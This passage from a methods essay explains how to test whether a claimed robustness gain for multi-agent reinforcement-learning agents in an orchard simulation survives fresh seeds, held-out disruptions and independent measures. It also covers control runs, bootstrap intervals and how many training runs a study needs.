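2. List every route by which the score can reach the agents, such as the reward, the ranking behind the reward, the choice of configuration and the choice of checkpoint.
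3. Before any training, fix the held-out disruptions, the independent measures, the number of runs and the analysis.
4. Tune the method and the baseline on separate tuning seeds with equal budgets, and save the trained policies.
5. Freeze every choice. Reveron-Fonseca's software recorded a digital fingerprint of the planned analysis and refused to reopen the test maps for a different one.
6. Retrain both methods from scratch on fresh seeds.
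7. Test all the saved policies once, both those from tuning and the new ones.
8. Report the result for every combination of conditions, including the disappointing ones.

Ideas that come up during the experiment can still be tested, but they need to be labeled as exploratory. Reveron-Fonseca added one control after looking at 46 of 80 runs and reported it that way.

### Eight cells

The tests involve three choices for each study: tuning or fresh seeds, training or held-out disruptions, and the selecting score or an independent measure. These make eight combinations, or cells. The gain in a cell is the method's average minus the baseline's average in that cell. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the effect of a disruption that is harder for both.

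To put apples and resilience scores on one scale, the experimenter divides each gain by the standard deviation of that measure across the baseline's training runs. The experimenter should use one fixed standard deviation per measure, calculated from the fresh runs under training disruptions. Otherwise, a disruption that makes the baseline's results vary more between runs would shrink the scaled gain even if the difference in apples stayed the same.

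These are invented results for a new way of training agents in the orchard, with the harvest after the disruption as the independent measure:

| Training runs | Disruptions | Selecting score | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning seeds | Training | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Tuning seeds | Held-out | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Fresh seeds | Training | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Fresh seeds | Held-out | 0.40 | 0.30 |

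A paper that gave only the tuning score used for selection would report a gain of 1.00. The gain falls to 0.75 on fresh seeds, to 0.40 when the disruptions are also new, and to 0.30 when the harvest replaces the score. So 30% of the reported gain persists in all the tests, and that is the number to use for a claim about general robustness.

Filling in the full table takes little more work than filling in its last row, because only the fresh runs require extra training. The policies from tuning already exist, and both measures can come from the same test episodes.

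### Why the shares depend on the order

The amount of the fall from 1.00 to 0.30 attributed to each cause depends on the order in which the changes are made. This order gives 0.25 for lucky seeds, 0.35 for familiar disruptions and 0.10 for quirks of the score, but another order would give different amounts from the same table.

| Order of the changes | Fresh seeds | Held-out disruptions | Independent measure |
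|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, disruptions, measure | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Seeds, measure, disruptions | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Disruptions, seeds, measure | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Disruptions, measure, seeds | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Measure, seeds, disruptions | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Measure, disruptions, seeds | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.250 |

The loss from changing the measure is 0.10 if that change comes last and 0.45 if it comes first, because the sources of inflation overlap. Suppose the agents have learned to leave apples uneaten just before step 500, which raises the score mainly when a removal follows. Either moving the removal or counting the harvest takes away most of that advantage, so the resulting loss is attributed to whichever change comes first.

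Making each change separately doesn't solve the problem. Starting from a gain of 1.00, using fresh seeds alone reduces it by 0.25, held-out disruptions alone by 0.50, and the independent measure alone by 0.45. These losses add up to 1.20, so a reader who summed them would conclude that none of the gain was real, even though 0.30 remains with all three changes together.

The four cells from 1.00 down to 0.30 aren't enough either. Suppose another study has the same four values, but its gain on fresh seeds and training disruptions is 0.70 on the independent measure instead of 0.50. That study's score is nearly accurate for familiar disruptions, and the main problem is that its agents don't generalise. Its team should vary the training disruptions, while the team in the example should both vary them and repair its score.

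If a single breakdown is necessary, the average over all six orders, known in game theory as the Shapley value, is a reasonable convention. The range should appear beside the average, but is sometimes small. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, giving the memoryless network the time added 26.6 points if the network had already been enlarged and 28.8 points if it had not.

### Control runs

The eight cells show how much of a gain persists but not which part of the method produced it. That takes control runs, which change one ingredient and go through the same training and tests. For a study like the apple study, where a reward comes from ranked recordings, five controls are useful:

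| Control | If it does as well as the real method |
|---|---|
| A reward learned from shuffled rankings | The ranking contributed nothing |
| A reward learned from rankings by apples eaten | The resilience score added nothing to a plain count |
| A reward learned from undisturbed recordings | The agents learned general restraint, and the disruptions in the recordings weren't needed |
| A simple hand-written rule | The tests don't require learning |
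| A policy trained only to maximise the score | Either the score is sound or the tests can't detect gaming |

Shuffling is necessary because even rewards that carry no information can produce real gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems with randomly assigned rewards. In one set of 16 runs, accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by 13.7 points on average, and the best run reached 57%. The researchers argue that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has. Handcrafted features could do something similar in the orchard, because almost any reward for staying apart may reduce competition for apples.

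In the shuffled control, the fitted weights may be close to zero because a random order contains little for the fitting method to learn. In a hybrid method, the agents would then be ordinary PPO agents, and the control would test nothing new. To avoid this, the experimenter can rescale the shuffled reward so that it varies as much as the real one. Each run should also use its own shuffle, because a single shuffle could help or harm by chance.

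The undisturbed recordings need a different ranking rule, because a run that serves as its own reference always has a resilience score of 1. The experimenter could rank them by the average level of the same four indicators.

A hand-written rule for the orchard might be to eat an apple only if at least three others would remain within two squares. Such rules can be hard to beat. In Huang and colleagues' supply chains, always intervening at the same buffer was the best choice in only 9.5% to 19.5% of episodes, but on digital infrastructure this rule did significantly better on average than the trained system.

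The policy trained only to maximise the score is a check on the tests. Its reward is the resilience score at the end of each episode, so training rewards it for exploiting the score's quirks. Suppose it gains 1.60 on the score and loses 0.50 on the harvest. This shows that the harvest can reveal gaming, and it gives the experimenter an example of gaming in this orchard. A new method whose gains follow the same pattern is suspect. If the score-trained policy doesn't even raise its score, the control is uninformative, because one reward per episode may be too little to learn from.

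### Why the training run is the unit

Extra episodes can't replace extra training runs, so the analysis has to treat the training run as the unit. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) calculates the error from ignoring this. Suppose a team trains ten pairs and tests each on 500 episodes, with the same spreads as before (0.05 between training runs and 0.40 between episodes). Treating all 5,000 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 0.006 instead of the correct 0.017, so the reported interval would be about a third of its proper width.

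The *hierarchical bootstrap* gives intervals that include both kinds of variation. *GraSP* (2026), a study of language-model agents, describes a version for comparing two methods. In the orchard it would work like this:

1. From the ten training runs, draw ten at random, allowing repeats.
2. Within each drawn run, draw 500 of its episodes at random, again allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the gain from the drawn episodes.
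4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

When the same policies appear in several cells, the experimenter should use the same drawn runs in each cell. The intervals for a drop between cells then reflect that a good run tends to do well under both kinds of disruption.

The bootstrap needs a fair number of runs. With three runs there are only ten different combinations to draw, and in one draw out of nine all three are copies of the same run. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which used three seeds, acknowledges that this makes its intervals only approximate. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) advises against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs because they find too many differences that don't exist. It recommends Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods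 to have different spreads. For most studies, the simplest sound analysis is to average each run's episodes into one number and compare those numbers with Welch's test.

Colas and colleagues also evaluated the Mann–Whitney test, which the apple study used. When one method's results were skewed and the other's were symmetrical, the test gave false alarms more often as the sample grew. This is a reason for caution about tests on 500 episodes per method.

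### How many runs a gain needs

For two methods with the same standard deviation between runs, the usual formula for the number of runs per method is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the true gain in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% threshold. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

| True gain | Runs per method |
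|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 28 |
| 0.40 | 99 |
| 0.30 | 175 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula to its own training runs, whose standard deviation was about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99, far more than almost anyone runs.

According to the table, a team in the invented example that planned for its announced gain of 1.00 would train 16 pairs per method. With those runs, it would detect the remaining gain of 0.30 only about one time in eight. The number of runs should therefore depend on the smallest gain that would still matter in the last cell.

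The formula needs an estimate of the standard deviation, usually from a pilot study, and small pilots tend to underestimate it. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) give an example of a comparison that needs 17 runs per method. A five-run pilot could plausibly underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the formula would then give only seven. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten, which is probably more realistic when each training run takes a lot of compute. The baseline's tuning runs can serve as the pilot if the team repeated one configuration often enough.

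Pairing the runs, by starting both methods from the same seed, can reduce the number needed, because some of the luck may be common to both and cancel out when the experimenter subtracts one result from the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) recommends this for multi-agent simulations. If the correlation between paired results is 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. But a shared seed doesn't guarantee similar luck, because the two methods soon use their random numbers in different ways. Reveron-Fonseca needed 11 paired seeds to detect a gap of 10 points, and the published spreads imply that about 12 unpaired seeds would have been enough.

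Once there are reasonably many test episodes, adding more helps less than adding training runs. Testing each policy three times instead of once lowered the number of seeds Reveron-Fonseca needed to detect a 5-point gap from 43 to 36. Yes-or-no verdicts are much noisier. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved policies of 30 training runs with new random numbers, the verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task changed for eight of them. Detecting a 10-point difference in that verdict would take 93 seeds, so a study should report success rates rather than count how many runs "solved" the task.

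### A drop that isn't significant

With few runs, noise can make even a large drop in performance on new conditions non-significant. Finding no significant drop is then almost no evidence that a method is robust, though researchers often conclude that it is.

Suppose the team in the example has ten fresh runs per method, and results under training and held-out disruptions have a correlation of 0.8 across runs. The measured gain falls from 0.75 to 0.40. The 95% interval for this drop of 0.35 is −0.24 to 0.94, so the drop is not statistically significant. The data are compatible both with a gain that grew slightly and with one that disappeared completely.

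To support a claim of robustness, the team has to decide in advance how large a drop would be acceptable and then show that the true drop is smaller. If the limit is half of the gain, the whole interval for the drop has to lie below 0.375. Even if the true drop were zero, the team would need about 45 runs per method for an 80% chance of showing this.

Small samples also produce false alarms. In 2018, Colas and colleagues compared five runs of a program with five more runs of the same program and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). Eight cells and several controls create many chances for such false alarms, so the plan should name one main comparison. The natural choice is the gain on an independent measure, using fresh seeds and held-out disruptions. The other cells can help explain the result, but nobody should search them for a more attractive one.

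### From results to a verdict

In the table below, a gain "persists" if its whole interval lies above the smallest gain that matters, and it "disappears" if the whole interval lies below it.

| Pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The gain persists in all eight cells | Learned robustness, for the kinds of disruption tested |
| It disappears on fresh seeds in every column | Selection inflation: one good policy, perhaps, but no evidence for the method |
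| On fresh seeds, it persists on both measures under training disruptions and disappears on both under held-out ones | Real adaptation to familiar disruptions; a narrower claim is still valid |
| It persists on the selecting score and disappears on the independent measure, under old and new disruptions | Metric gaming |
| On fresh seeds, it persists only on the selecting score under training disruptions | A quirk of the score that works only on the familiar schedule |
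| It shrinks from cell to cell but persists in the last one | Mixed: a real gain with inflation; report the last cell as the result |
| It persists on the independent measure but not on the selecting score | A real improvement that the score misses |
| It persists in all eight cells, but the shuffled control does equally well | Learned robustness that the ranking didn't cause |
| The interval in the last cell includes both zero and a worthwhile gain | Undecided; more training runs would help |
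| Two good independent measures move in opposite directions | Undecided, and more runs won't help, because the verdict depends on which outcome matters more |

Many small studies will probably be inconclusive. The invented example would be too, unless the team did far more than 16 runs per method. Even so, it is useful to learn that an announced gain of 1.00 shrinks to an uncertain 0.30.

### The verdict on the apple study

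Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues filled some of these cells. Their comparison of candidates with removals at step 500 belongs in the row for tuning seeds and training disruptions. The final test used held-out disruptions, but the main text doesn't say whether the researchers retrained the winning configuration first, so the results could belong in either held-out row. The test in the larger orchard required new training and moved the removal to a new step. Both tests include the resilience score and the harvest, although the researchers had also used the harvest to help choose the configuration.

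The pattern most closely matches a real improvement that the score doesn't capture, because the hybrid agents' clearest gains were in the harvest and in keeping the orchard alive. This is fairly good evidence that the trained agents tested had learned robustness in the broad sense, but we can't judge the method without knowing the number of training runs. It is also unclear whether the gain came from the ranking or the handcrafted features.

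One modest experiment in the small orchard would address both doubts. It would compare three kinds of agents, with 20 new training runs of each:

- hybrid agents whose reward comes from the real resilience ranking
- hybrid agents whose reward comes from a shuffled ranking of the same 500 recordings, with a new shuffle for each run
- PPO agents with the plain reward of 1 per apple

The configuration is already fixed, so the researchers would need no tuning or new recordings. They would test every pair on removals at step 500 and on the three disruptions of the final test, with the removal moved to random steps. The main outcome would be the number of apples eaten after the first disruption, which is close to what the orchard is for, though not fully independent. New training runs would remove the luck in the original choice. The researchers can calculate the resilience score from the same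 episodes.

With 20 runs of each kind, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The real effect could easily be that large, because the hybrid agents emptied the larger orchard much less often than the PPO agents did. If the result is unclear, the researchers could add 20 more runs of each kind, provided the plan allows it and both tests use a significance threshold of about 0.03 instead of 0.05.

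If the agents with the real ranking clearly beat those with shuffled rankings, the ranking works. Another 20 runs with rankings by apples eaten would then show whether the resilience score is a better guide than that simple count. If both kinds of hybrid agents beat the PPO agents by similar amounts, the features explain the improvement. If all three kinds do about equally well, the original lead probably came from a lucky training run.

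The experiment needs little compute. The 60 runs need 30 million training steps, and 50 test episodes of 5,000 steps per pair add another 15 million. Reveron-Fonseca's laptop ran 38 million training steps in about 24 hours. If the orchard runs at a similar speed and the second agent doubles the work, the whole experiment would take two or three days.

### A version for a few runs

When training runs cost thousands of dollars each, a team may be able to afford only five or six per method. The team can still learn a lot if it tries to answer fewer questions.

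The team saves the most work by not tuning. If it fixes one configuration in advance, perhaps from an earlier paper, it can skip the four cells for tuning seeds because nothing was selected on those seeds. The remaining four cells all use the same trained policies. Several other checks need no training, such as testing a hand-written rule, moving or removing the disruption, and feeding invented curves into the score.

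The team also has to limit itself to large effects. In Colas and colleagues' 2019 simulations, Welch's test with five runs per method detected a gain of 2 standard deviations 77% of the time but a gain of 1 only 27% of the time. If the runs are paired, the team can use a sign-flip test, which compares the measured average difference with the averages that would arise if each pair's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. With five pairs, its p-value can't fall below 0.0625 even if the new method wins every time, but adding a sixth pair lets it reach 0.031.

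A narrow spread among a few runs doesn't show that their average is reliable. On two tasks in *CRAX*, three runs happened to agree and gave a tight interval that the next 17 runs contradicted. A standard deviation from a larger published study of the same task is often a better guide than one from three runs. The paper should also show every run as a separate point, so that readers can see how few runs the average is based on.

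A team with only one trained policy can still test it on new disruptions and score it with an independent measure, as long as the team limits its claim to that policy.
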